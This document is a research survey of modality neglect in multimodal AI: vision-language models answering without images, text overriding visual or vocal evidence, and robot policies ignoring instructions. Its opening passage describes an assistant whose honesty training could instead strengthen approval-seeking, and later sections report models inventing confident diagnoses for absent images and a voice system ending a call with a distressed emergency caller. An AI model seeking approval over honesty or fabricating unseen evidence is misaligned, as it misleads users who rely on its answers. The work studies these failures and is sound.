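Developers train language models in several stages and intend some later stages to shape the model's values. Blocking could make such a stage less effective if the model's behaviour already earns most of the reward. Suppose a developer first trains an assistant to win users' approval and then rewards it for honesty, but only on questions where honest answers also please users. The assistant would score well from the start, so the second stage might mainly strengthen its pursuit of approval.

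High reward at the end of this stage would not show that the assistant had become honest. A better check would use questions where the honest answer differs from the one that wins approval, just as the maze tests separated colour from shape. High reward at the start of the stage would also be a warning sign, because the assistant's earlier behaviour would already be enough to earn it.

Training an agent on a new goal may only add that goal to the old one, even when the two have nothing in common. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross of another colour still strongly preferred diamonds and blue objects. Neither appeared in the second stage, so the agent was never rewarded for ignoring them.

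The obvious response is to include cases in which the old behaviour fails. In latent policy gradients, adding a second object that shares features with the old goal but earns no reward does this, and training then lowers the value of those features. But in Kamin's discrimination experiment, rats neglected an informative light that they should have learned about according to the Rescorla-Wagner rule. An agent's early training could likewise be harder to overcome than these models suggest.

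## Visual questions answered without the image

Researchers noticed about a decade ago that the wording of a question about a picture often gives away the answer. *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of models that neglect one modality, cites a 2016 model that scored competitively without the image. Another study from that year found that models relied on the first few words of the question. In a later counting test, a model answered "two" 51% of the time.

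*Multi-Modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues, 2026) recounts how dataset designers responded by making the wording of questions less useful for guessing the answers. The original VQA dataset (2015) let models score highly by giving the most common answer to each type of question. Its successor, VQAv2 (2017), paired each question with two images that had different answers, so a model that ignores the image can be right about only one of them. In VQA-CP (2018), the most common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets. VQAv2 weakens the text cue during training, whereas VQA-CP leaves it in the training data and gives lower test scores to models that have learned it.

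These repairs made guessing from the question less successful, but later datasets exposed new shortcuts. The remaining reliance on shortcuts is hard to measure. A multimodal model can beat a text-only one merely because it has more trainable weights, as Sim and colleagues point out, so the difference in score does not show how much it uses the image. Madaan and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the models the same and replacing the image, the question or both with random ones from the same benchmark. They took a majority vote of three models with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters. The table gives the accuracy on four of their 23 benchmarks.

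| Benchmark | Correct image and question (%) | Random image (%) | Random question (%) | Both random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (is an object present?) | 90 | 56 | 50 | 50 |
| MMMU (college-level problems) | 45 | 38 | 31 | 27 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 77 | 61 | 30 | 26 |
| MMBench, Chinese version (general skills) | 80 | 34 | 70 | 28 |

On AI2D, the models lost only 16 points when they had the wrong diagram. On MMBench, they barely needed the question, because the answer options stayed the same and often only one fitted the picture. In one example, a model saw two creatures, received an unrelated question about a giraffe, and still chose "symbiotic" from a list of relationships. Madaan and colleagues think designers caused this problem by concentrating on text-only shortcuts. Only four of the 23 benchmarks clearly required both inputs. POPE is one of them, because it pairs each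 image with some questions whose answer is yes and others whose answer is no.

Larger models did not rely less on a single input. On MMMU, the 34-billion-parameter model beat the 8-billion-parameter one by 7 points, whether the models were given the correct image or a random one. The random-image scores may understate how well the models can answer from the text alone, since a random image can mislead a model that uses it.

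### Answers about missing images

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) presents Phantom-0, a test developed at Stanford University that asks models 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, without attaching any image. GPT-5 judged the answers, and an answer counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. The tested models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

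The invented details could be very specific. When asked about the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each. It diagnosed disease more often than it gave a normal result or no diagnosis, and the diseases included heart attacks and melanoma. However, the prompt in this test falsely stated that an image was attached.

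A high mirage rate shows that a model fails to notice when an image is missing, but not that it ignores the images it receives. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, point out that ordinary training includes no examples with absent or mismatched images, so it never teaches a model how to respond to them.

The benchmark results are more relevant to cue competition. Asadi and colleagues gave four frontier models the questions from six benchmarks, with and without the images or video frames. Without the visual input, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The share kept ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on medical ones.

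Those percentages include lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU that the researchers ran with four answer options, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 25%. If we subtract that from both scores, the model kept 22.9 of 51 points, or 45%.

GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks in this comparison when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. On MMMU-Pro, its accuracy fell in 23 of the 30 subjects. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model answers more cautiously when it is told the image is missing, and otherwise exploits hidden patterns in the questions. The request for a guess may also have led it to put less effort into its answers. In either case, benchmark designers who ask a model to guess will overlook some questions that it can answer from the text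 alone.

The clearest evidence that text can be enough comes from Asadi and colleagues, who fine-tuned a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays from the ReXVQA benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier multimodal model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from those of models that had the X-rays, which is a problem for any monitor that relies on such explanations.

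The comparison favours the small model, because the radiologists presumably hadn't studied thousands of questions in the same style. But the result still shows that the wording of ReXVQA's training questions predicts the answers to new ones. A vision-language model trained on them could therefore do well without learning to use the image, which is the condition for cue competition. The scores on the other benchmarks are weaker evidence, because they measure how predictable the test questions are, and developers' training questions may be more or less predictable. Models may also know some test questions from copies on the internet.

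Somewhat newer models still produce mirages. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3. A quarter of the inputs had the correct image, and the rest had a black image or a wrong one from the same or another field. The mirage rate is a share of all inputs, so a model that answered everything would score 75%. The rates ranged from 57.3% to 75.0%, so even the best model answered about 76% of the questions whose image was wrong or black. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, and these rates may not apply to them.

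### Blurring the evidence

In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) tested a less drastic change than removing or replacing the image. Software located the part of the image relevant to the question, such as a spoon in a question about a spoon, and blurred only that part. Zhang then compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after the blur using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A sample counted as insensitive if the divergence was below 0.05. Across six open models and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of samples were insensitive.

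This threshold allows some change in the model's confidence. If the probability of "yes" falls from 90% to 80% on a yes-or-no question, the divergence is about 0.04, so the sample still counts as insensitive. The rest of the picture may also be enough to answer the question. When Zhang blurred the whole image for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the insensitive share fell from 41.5% to 6%, so this model was using its images, though perhaps not the part that should have determined the answer.

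Different models tended to be insensitive on the same samples, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. Redundancy could explain this, since any model can do without a detail if the wording or the rest of the scene reveals the answer. The relationship between insensitivity and error differed by benchmark. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of samples and on none of the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, it was wrong on 15% of the least sensitive fifth and 25% of the most sensitive fifth.

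Zhang also argues that the visual information reaches the encoder but is lost before the model answers. On 83 samples with low sensitivity, a linear classifier could distinguish blurred images from clear ones using the encoder's output, with 72% to 79% accuracy. Blurring changed the model's most likely token on only 2% to 11% of these samples. But guessing would give the classifier 50% accuracy, and detecting blur is much easier than recognising a spoon. The encoder may have registered the blur without representing the detail needed for the answer.

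Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blurred whole images in seven steps and counted the answers that never changed. At the strongest blur, which made outlines unrecognisable, the three models kept 29% to 48% of their answers, averaged over twelve benchmarks. On RePOPE, a relabelled version of POPE, about half the answers stayed the same. Of these, 93% were correct, although overall accuracy had dropped from 93% to 57%.

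A model that uses images properly could produce the same pattern on RePOPE. For example, it might examine every clear picture but answer "no" whenever it can't make anything out. As the blur increased, its "yes" answers would change to "no". Its original "no" answers, about half of the total, would stay the same and be as accurate as they were with the clear pictures.

### Two possible kinds of mirage

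A model that gives the same answer without the image may be relying on the wording, or it may behave internally as if it had a picture. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) call the first textual biases and the second spurious images, and suggest that they need different remedies. Removing clues from the text of training questions might fix textual biases but would probably not prevent spurious images.

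To look for mirages inside two open models, the researchers labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image. They labelled it not mirage-like if the model said, without the image, that it couldn't answer or was unsure. Slightly rewording a question sometimes changed the label, producing pairs of responses about the same image with opposite labels. The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the label from a model's internal activity while it has the image.

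On radiology questions, probes that used one response at a time were right 72% to 75% of the time, and probes that compared the two responses in a pair were right 96% to 97% of the time. On MMMU-Pro, the single-response probes were right 58% to 65% of the time and the paired probes 79% to 91%. Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that the radiology questions produce more spurious images because they contain few textual clues, but they leave causal tests to later work.

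Comparing a model's answers with the labels is also a poor way to tell whether it used the image. If the wording suggests that an X-ray is normal and it is normal, a model can examine the X-ray carefully and still give the same answer it would have given without it.

### Whether models use the image when they need it

Ahmed and colleagues calculate what a model loses by ignoring the image. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer, and let H stand for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the best model that ignores the image has a higher average loss than the best model overall, by exactly

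H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

This difference is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose the wording determines the answer to 90% of training questions. For the other 10%, it leaves two equally likely answers, and the image determines which is correct. Ignoring the image adds log 2, or 0.69, to the loss on each of those questions, but only 0.07 to the average loss. A model could therefore come very close to the lowest possible loss while guessing on every question that depends on the image.

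However, its prediction error on those questions would stay large enough to drive learning about the image. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that gradient starvation prevents this, but their proof compares finished models and does not cover training. A model might equally learn to rely on the text when it is sufficient and on the image otherwise.

Asadi and colleagues partly tested this possibility. They discarded every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. They then gave the models the remaining questions with the images.

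| Accuracy with images on the remaining questions (%) | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 67.1 | 68.2 | 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical exams) | 41.1 | 39.1 | 52.3 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 15.4 | 22.1 | 23.2 |

Guessing would score 25% on MMMU-Pro, so the models must have used the images there. The same models had answered 45% to 50% of the full benchmark without any images, so a model can score well without images and still have real visual skill. On MicroVQA, they did about as well as guessing among five options. They may be unable to interpret microscope images, or they may ignore the images in favour of misleading text. The benefit of having the image also varied widely across Ahmed and colleagues' ten fields, from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points.

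Zhou and colleagues looked inside smaller models for visual evidence that was available but unused. They took pairs of pictures from *Vision Language Models are Biased*, each with a normal picture and a version edited to change the number of legs or other parts. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters counted correctly in 138 normal pictures, but gave the same answer for 131 of the edited versions. The researchers trained probes to read the count from each layer of the language model. In half of the cases where the model gave the usual number for an edited picture, a probe at an intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above 50%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the share was 62.5%. The evidence had therefore often passed from the encoder into the language model.

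To test whether the count in an edited picture affected the model's answer, researchers copied the internal activity produced by that picture into the model while it processed the normal one. Copying early or middle layers had little effect. Copying the last layer, which carries over the full effect of the edit, raised the odds of the edited picture's true count against the usual one by only about 35%. These results don't show whether the model never learned to use the count or whether a stronger expectation overrides it.

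A better test would keep the visual task the same and vary what the text predicts. Researchers could show a model drawings of invented creatures, ask it to count their legs, and mention in half the questions that the species usually has four. If the model miscounts even without the hint, it lacks the skill. If it miscounts only when given a misleading hint, it has learned to use the image but the text overrides it, as in other cue-conflict tests.

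Testing whether competition during training caused the neglect would require fine-tuning two copies of the same model on the same drawings and answers, with questions that give the answer away for only one copy. If that copy later counted worse than the other on questions without hints, the text would have overshadowed the image. A test of blocking would also need a third copy that learned the revealing wording before it saw the drawings.

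## When text and image disagree

A model that neglects an image may have learned to use both the image and the text, but give the text more weight when it answers. This is the main alternative to the idea that cues compete during training. If this alternative is right, the neglect should vary with the quality of the inputs, because a model that weighs its evidence should rely more on the image when the text becomes less reliable.

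In *Words or Vision* (2025), Deng, Cao and colleagues tested whether vision-language models have "blind faith in text" by giving them text that contradicted the image. According to Xie and Alanwar's *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), ten models followed the text over the image, and corrupted text sharply lowered their accuracy.

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) found in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* that models differ in whether they favour the image or the text. They paired pictures with false captions, such as a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked four models to report either the picture or the caption. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision did much worse when asked about the caption, because they tended to name what was in the picture. Qwen2.5-VL favoured the caption on two sets of tiny photographs but was fairly balanced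 on the other sets. Its preference may therefore have depended on how well it could identify what was in the picture.

### Evidence, weights and a prior

Psychologists once had a similar debate about people. A ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the dummy, which suggested that vision dominates hearing. When later experiments made vision less reliable, for example by blurring it, the other sense gained influence. The usual explanation is reliability weighting, in which people weight each cue by how precise it currently is, as an ideal Bayesian observer would.

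Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, applied the same method to four small open models. Each of their 2,765 examples has a question, plus a passage and an image that support different answers. The researchers made 36 versions of each example by combining six levels of image blur with six levels of text corruption, in which random words replaced a growing share of the passage. Degrading either the image or the passage moved the models towards the answer supported by the other.

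They describe a model's choice with the formula

s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π

Here s is the logarithm of the odds that the model gives the text's answer rather than the image's, so s is positive when the text's answer is more likely. The prior, π, is the same quantity when the model has only the question. The text evidence, e_T, is the change from the prior when the model also has the passage, and e_V is the change when it has the image instead. The weights β_T and β_V are the only fitted parameters, and they are the same for all examples in a dataset. If both weights are 1, the formula is Bayes' rule for two independent pieces of evidence.

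In an invented example, a passage says that a door is green and a photograph shows a red door. The question alone favours neither answer, so the prior log-odds are zero. With only the passage, the log-odds of "green" are 3, a 95% probability. With only the photograph, they are −1.2, a 77% probability of "red". The model gives the text a weight of 0.6 and the image a weight of 1.

| Inputs | Text evidence | Image evidence | Combined log-odds | Probability of "green" |
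|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear passage, clear photograph | 3.0 | −1.2 | 0.6 | 65% |
| Clear passage, blurred photograph | 3.0 | −0.3 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Garbled passage, clear photograph | 1.0 | −1.2 | −0.6 | 35% |

In the first row, the model weights the image more but still follows the text, because the passage provides much stronger evidence. Someone who only counted its answers would conclude that it was biased towards text.

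Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on versions with at most one damaged input, then predicted the models' preferences on new examples with both inputs damaged. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation for three models and 69% for the fourth, Gemma 3. A rule that follows the more confident input explained 22 to 35 percentage points less, and fixing both weights at 1 reduced the explained variation by 14 to 32 points. Adding an interaction between the two kinds of evidence barely improved the fit. The same weights predicted preferences almost as well as refitted ones when the researchers damaged the inputs in new ways, by blacking out parts of the image and making the passage less relevant.

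On undamaged inputs, the average text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the average image evidence, unsurprisingly, because the passage states an answer while the model has to interpret the image. Two models, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V, gave text only 0.56 to 0.68 times as much weight as the image. After weighting, the text's contribution for Qwen3.5 was 0.95 times the image's on scanned documents, 1.14 times on ordinary photographs and 1.94 times on real-world scenes. Its preference for text rose in the same order. Qwen2.5-VL gave text 1.06 to 1.45 times as much weight as the image, so some models do have a modest bias towards text.

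The passage in these experiments was part of the prompt, whereas in the leg-counting tests the image competed with the model's language prior, which was not in the prompt. The researchers did not vary the prior independently. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) examines the conflict between image and prior in eleven open models. Whether a model follows an image that contradicts its expectations depends on the clarity of the image and the strength of the prior, and the two act independently. Blurring the image reduced its influence whether the prior was weak or strong.

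### A marker on a ruler

Xie and Alanwar used a task in which a model could give an answer between the image cue and the text cue. Six vision-language models estimated the position of a marker on a ruled line. The image showed the marker as a blob with one of six levels of blur and noise. A sentence also gave the position, as anything from an exact value to an interval half the length of the scale. In the conflict trials, the two cues differed by 0.05 or 0.10.

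The answer reveals the weight of each cue. If the image puts the marker at 0.60, the sentence puts it at 0.50, and the model answers 0.53, the image has a weight of 0.3. When both cues have bell-shaped errors, the ideal weight for the image is

σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_V²)

where σ_T and σ_V are the typical errors of the text and the image. If the text is typically off by 0.04 and the image by 0.02, the image should have a weight of 0.8. Xie and Alanwar estimated these errors from trials in which the model had only one cue, so the ideal took into account how well each model could read the ruler.

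All six models gave the image more weight when the ideal observer would, but they adjusted too little. Across the 36 combinations of image and sentence quality, the slope of the model's weight against the ideal weight ranged from 0.11 to 0.82, where 1 would be a full adjustment. These slopes are for an ideal observer that treats every position in the stated interval as equally likely. With the bell-shaped approximation above, they ranged from 0.23 to 0.99, so the size of the shortfall depends partly on how the observer interprets the sentence.

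Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated interval. An average image weight of 0.3 could therefore come from a model that gives the text's midpoint on 70% of trials and reads the ruler on the other 30%, without combining the two sources. Answering with the midpoint is a poor strategy, because a sentence that places the marker between 0.4 and 0.6 gives no reason to prefer 0.5.

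The two tasks measure different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that models blend their evidence. Barua and colleagues measured the probabilities of two competing answers. A model can use both sources to set those probabilities and still give an answer that matches only one of them. Unlike a choice between a red door and a green one, the ruler task allows an answer between the two estimates, but the models often failed to give one.

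The models also poorly used very weak or very precise images. When Xie and Alanwar removed the ruler's markings, five models gave the image an average weight of 0.00 to 0.07, although the ideal was 0.02 to 0.20. In contrast, Qwen3-VL-32B gave a clean image a weight of 0.70 even when the sentence stated an exact value.

Their second experiment tested the language prior. They recoloured objects in photographs, making bananas purple and stop signs green, and gradually removed the colour from the pictures. Half the questions named the object ("What color is the banana inside the box?") and the other half called it only "the object". Naming the object should let its usual colour influence the answer without changing the image.

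On the clean images, the models reported the altered colour 64% to 79% of the time, and naming the object lowered the probability of that answer by only 0.04 to 0.09. In five of the six models, the prior's relative effect grew as the colour faded, which is the direction expected if the models weigh the prior against the image. The effect rose from 6–12% of the score without the name on clean images to 10–36% at the fourth level of fading. However, a Bayesian prediction based on each model's own prior and image evidence failed a calibration check, so the experiment doesn't show how close the models came to ideal weighing.

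The small effect is surprising because models almost always answered from the prior in the leg-counting tests. The difference may be because a purple banana provides strong visual evidence, while a fifth leg changes only a small part of the picture and the model has to count to notice it.

### Visual evidence that does not reach the answer

If a model weighs its inputs against each other, the input it overrides should still leave a trace inside it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, looked for this trace by reconstructing pictures from the internal activity of three models that almost always miscounted the legs of altered animals. A separately trained network redrew each picture from the activity at the image patches in the language model's last layer. This network had been trained only on ordinary photographs, so any extra legs it drew were unlikely to come from its training.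 People who examined the reconstructions found the altered number of legs in 93% to 98% of them.

The researchers then tested whether models could use or ignore such evidence on request. They used 3,049 altered pictures, such as a purple sunflower or the Eiffel Tower in a desert. A model passed an example only if it preferred the picture's answer when told to consider only the image, and the usual answer when told to ignore the image. Six models passed 14.7% of the examples on average, and 43.4% when a sentence making the same claim replaced the picture.

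Almost all of this gap came from a failure to follow the image. The models followed the evidence 73.9% of the time when it was a sentence but only 45.7% of the time when it was an image. They were about equally good at ignoring sentences (69.5%) and images (68.9%). However, the sentence stated the answer outright, so the comparison does not show that the models gave images less weight than equally strong text.

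Models also failed in the opposite direction. When shown a watermelon with a red rind and told to ignore the image, one answered that watermelons are red on the outside. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) found a similar pattern in questions about the usual colour of recoloured objects. The usual colour had a high probability in the early layers, but the colour in the picture was more probable by the last layer. An inability to see the image can't explain these errors.

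Li and colleagues shifted the balance between text and image without teaching the original models anything new about images. They identified a single direction in the internal activity of fine-tuned copies and adjusted the original models along it. This raised the share of examples passed from 14.7% to 37.7%, while adjusting along a random direction reduced it to 5.9%. The original models could therefore use at least some of the evidence they had neglected.

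Reconstruction alone is weaker evidence of this, because the network that redraws the picture has several layers of its own and might extract details that the language model can't. The information also has to travel from the image patches to the position where the model produces its answer. According to *Believing Is Seeing*, this happens in the second half of the network, where a small set of attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) write the evidence into the answer. With those heads removed, the model answered from its prior. But amplifying them recovered the image-based answer in only 12% to 33% of the cases where the model had followed its prior.

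Hua and colleagues examined the model's internal activity at the position where it produces its answer. Simple classifiers could read the content of both the picture and the caption from this activity, and could also tell whether the two agreed. When examples with the same picture clustered together more strongly than examples with the same caption, the model tended to report the picture, and vice versa. The difference in strength between the two kinds of clustering had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy. The models therefore had the information they needed to detect the conflict, but often failed to reorganise it to suit the question.

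Two further studies support the idea that models leave visual information unused, but they don't show why. According to a summary in *The Cost of Language* (Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that vision encoders contained the information needed for visual tasks but the language model failed to use it. *Seeing but Not Believing* found that models often attend to the correct part of the image and still answer incorrectly. Attention shows where a model draws information from, but not whether it extracts the right detail.

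Paruchuri and colleagues tested how much seven models depend on detail in text and in images. They grouped the models' internal representations of tokens into 256 clusters and replaced each token's representation with its cluster's average. This keeps the general type of content but erases what distinguishes a token from similar ones. On six visual tasks, erasing text detail lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points, while erasing visual detail lowered it by 6.5.

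The researchers acknowledge that the comparison between image and text is unfair. The erased text included the question and the answer options, without which no model could do the task. They also erased text and images at different layers, text in layer 12 and images in layer 16. In an exploratory test, erasing visual detail lowered scores by 22 points at the encoder's output but by only 2 at layer 16. By then, the models may have stopped using the image or already copied what they needed from it to other positions.

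### When the words contradict the voice

Audio models allow a more direct test of whether one cue suppresses another, because researchers can remove the words from a recording and leave much of the voice intact. *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?* (Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani, 2026) introduces VoxParadox, a set of 2,000 synthetic clips in which the words contradict the voice. An elderly-sounding speaker might claim to be a child, or several speakers might say that only one person is talking. On average, twelve models answered questions about the voice correctly 15.3% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and gave the answer suggested by the words 64.3% of the time.

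Pang and colleagues then played the clips backwards, which made the words unintelligible but preserved features such as pitch, volume and timbre. Without further training, Audio Flamingo 3 improved from 17.4% to 38.8% and GPT-4o Audio from 8.6% to 43.9%, so the models must already have had some skill that the words were suppressing. The test resembles weakening the competing cue after conditioning and seeing the response to the neglected cue recover, as the comparator hypothesis predicts.

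But even the best of the seven models in this test remained below 45%, so suppression can't be the whole explanation. Audio Flamingo 3 failed to use some of the information it had about the voice, since classifiers could identify the voice's attributes from the model's activity much more accurately than the model did in its answers. It also lost information before the language model could use it. Pitch, volume and speed became harder to read in the deeper layers of the audio encoder, and more information was lost on the way to the language model. Fine-tuning raised the score to 34.8% when the model received only the encoder's final output, and to 60.0% when it could also draw on earlier layers.

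*When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) introduced a dataset of 57,602 conflicts between audio and text. Even when told to trust the audio, models favoured the text far more often than they favoured one text over another when two texts conflicted. A general tendency to accept written claims can't explain that difference. The models might give audio too little weight, or audio might provide weaker evidence because the model must first recognise the speech.

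Strengthening the neglected input inside the model does not always help. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) tested six audio models on 3,594 conflicts involving emotion, speaker identity, and sarcasm or pacing. None of the methods it tried for amplifying the audio pathway restored answers based on the voice. But one of those methods also failed on the task other researchers had designed it for, so its failure here does not show that the models lacked the information.

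A model may also recognise a cue when asked about it but not act on it otherwise. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) studied this in voice assistants, which could mostly recognise distress, fear or sarcasm when asked directly but otherwise acted on the caller's words. In a case described by Language Log in *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay* (2026), a crying caller to an emergency line insisted that everything was fine, and GPT Realtime 2 ended the call.

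### When vision wins

Images can also be the stronger input. *Seeing Sound, Hearing Sight* (Jia, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models and 15 people on finding the source of a sound in a picture. In one condition, a bark came from the location of a cat, while a silent dog was visible elsewhere in the picture. People still located the sound better than chance, but IS3, one of the strongest existing models, fell almost to chance.

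Training offers a simple explanation for this neglect of sound, which looks like the reverse of blind faith in text. In many datasets for this task, the source of the sound is a single large object near the centre of the picture, so a model can find it without using the sound. Many also use a single audio channel, which lacks the differences between what the two ears hear that help people judge direction. A model can't learn a cue that is missing from its training data, so this explanation doesn't require blocking or a low weight.

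Jia and colleagues fine-tuned IS3 on simulated stereo sound and more varied pictures. Its accuracy on medium-sized objects, averaged over five conditions, rose from 21.3% to 30.0%. Pictures with two to five objects of the same kind, only one of which makes the sound, test whether the model had learned to use direction. For medium-sized objects in these pictures, the fine-tuned model chose the right kind of object 89.5% of the time but the correct one only 14.3% of the time, which is no better than choosing at random among the objects of that kind. People chose the correct one 63.9% of the time. The model had apparently learned which objects make which sounds, but not how to tell where a sound comes from.

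Image, audio and text can also all disagree with one another. *Tri-PvP* (Piao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 8,000 such examples. The answer supported by the image was the most common response in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and type of evidence, and audio was usually the weakest input.

The form of the evidence mattered as well as its modality. When the audio was a spoken sentence, Qwen2.5-Omni followed the image 49.7% of the time if it was a photograph and 12.7% of the time if it was a picture of a written sentence. Gemma 4 showed the opposite pattern for sound. When the image was a photograph, it followed recordings of real sounds 0.9% of the time and spoken sentences 25.4% of the time. Piao and colleagues suggest that this reflects the encoders' training, since image encoders usually learn to represent the content of pictures, while many audio encoders learn to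 transcribe speech. This explanation would also fit VoxParadox, where models followed the words over the voice even though both came through the same audio channel.

### How weighing could hide blocking

Much of the neglect in these experiments looks like a failure to use what the model has already learned. The influence of an image or a voice changes when researchers degrade the competing cue, rephrase the question or adjust the model's internal activity, without further training. The comparator hypothesis fits this better than the Rescorla-Wagner account of blocking, under which the model would have learned little about the neglected cue.

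The comparator account matches the language prior more closely than it matches a misleading passage. In that account, the competing cue is absent from the test and the animal recalls it from memory, whereas a misleading passage is present in the prompt. With the language prior, a picture of a five-legged dog brings up the usual answer, four, even though nothing in the prompt mentions it, and this recalled answer competes with the count in the picture.

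However, a good fit to the weighing formula does not rule out blocking. Kamin tested the light alone, and the nearest equivalent here is the image evidence, e_V, which Barua and colleagues measured without the passage. If earlier text training had left a model poor at interpreting images, its e_V would be small. A blurred image would also produce a small e_V, so the formula can predict the model's choices accurately without showing why the evidence is weak.

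Training may also have set the weights, which the researchers fitted to each model's behaviour and do not claim to explain. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* describes one proposal, that audio models inherit a preference for words from the text-only language models they are built on. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, similarly attribute the neglect of visual detail to training that focuses on converting images into the language model's textual form. Either process could leave a model biased towards text, even if it had learned to interpret audio or images well.

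The two-copy experiment from the previous section, in which only one copy's training questions reveal the answers, could distinguish these possibilities if researchers measured evidence and weights separately. They would test both copies on new drawings, first with neutral questions and then with misleading passages. If the revealing questions weakened learning about the images, the copy trained on those questions should have a lower e_V. If they only taught it to rely more on the text, the two copies should have the same e_V but different weights.

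## Robot policies that ignore an instruction or a visual marker

Robot policies often use the image and neglect the text, which is the reverse of the fault seen in most vision-language models. Vision itself therefore can't be the cause of the neglect.

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks that *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes as the dominant benchmark for vision-language-action policies. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the policy OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction on tasks where the robot puts a particular grocery item in a basket. It succeeded about as often as with the original instruction. When they named a different item in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to fetch the original item.

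In tests by Fei and colleagues, rewording the instructions lowered success by 25 percentage points on average. This could not happen if the policies ignored the instructions entirely, so the paper's conclusion that such policies "tend to ignore language instructions completely" is stronger than its results support. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), success on paraphrased instructions ranged from 51% to 82% across policies.

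### When the scene gives away the task

People usually record robot demonstrations by repeating one task in a fixed scene, so a scene with a cabinet nearly always comes with the instruction to open the cabinet. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls the result information collapse, meaning that the instruction adds almost no information about the right action because the image already reveals the instruction.

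They express this with conditional mutual information, the same kind of quantity as Ahmed and colleagues' measure of what an image adds to a question. With L for the instruction, A for the action, V for the image and H for entropy, the information that the instruction adds about the action once we know the image is

I(L; A | V) = H(L | V) − H(L | V, A) ≤ H(L | V)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the instruction for someone who sees only the image. The second is the uncertainty left when that person also sees the action. The second term can't be negative, so the information the instruction adds about the action can't exceed the first term.

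Suppose a kitchen contains a cup and a drawer. If every demonstration there tells the robot to pick up the cup, H(L | V) is zero and the instruction adds no information. If half the demonstrations tell it to open the drawer instead, and its movement shows which instruction it received, the instruction adds 1 bit. If only 5% are for the drawer, the instruction adds 0.29 bits. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) had earlier derived a similar limit for biased robot data.

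LIBERO's suites differ in how much the scene reveals about the task. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one scene, so the instruction can add at most 3.3 bits of information about which task to do. In the other three suites, the scene largely identifies the task. Lian and colleagues trained a policy on all four suites without any instructions. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) took three policies trained in the ordinary way and removed the instructions only at test. The table shows success rates without instructions.

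| Suite | Trained without instructions (%) | OpenVLA-OFT (%) | π0 (%) | π0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2 | 83.2 | 28.0 | 68.2 |
| Object | 99.6 | 98.2 | 26.8 | 56.6 |
| Long | 86.0 | 85.0 | 15.6 | 71.6 |
| Goal | 9.8 | 10.0 | 3.4 | 10.2 |

The first column of results confirms that policies can succeed from the scene alone in three suites. In LIBERO-Goal, most scores are close to 10%, the success rate of a policy that always performs the same task.

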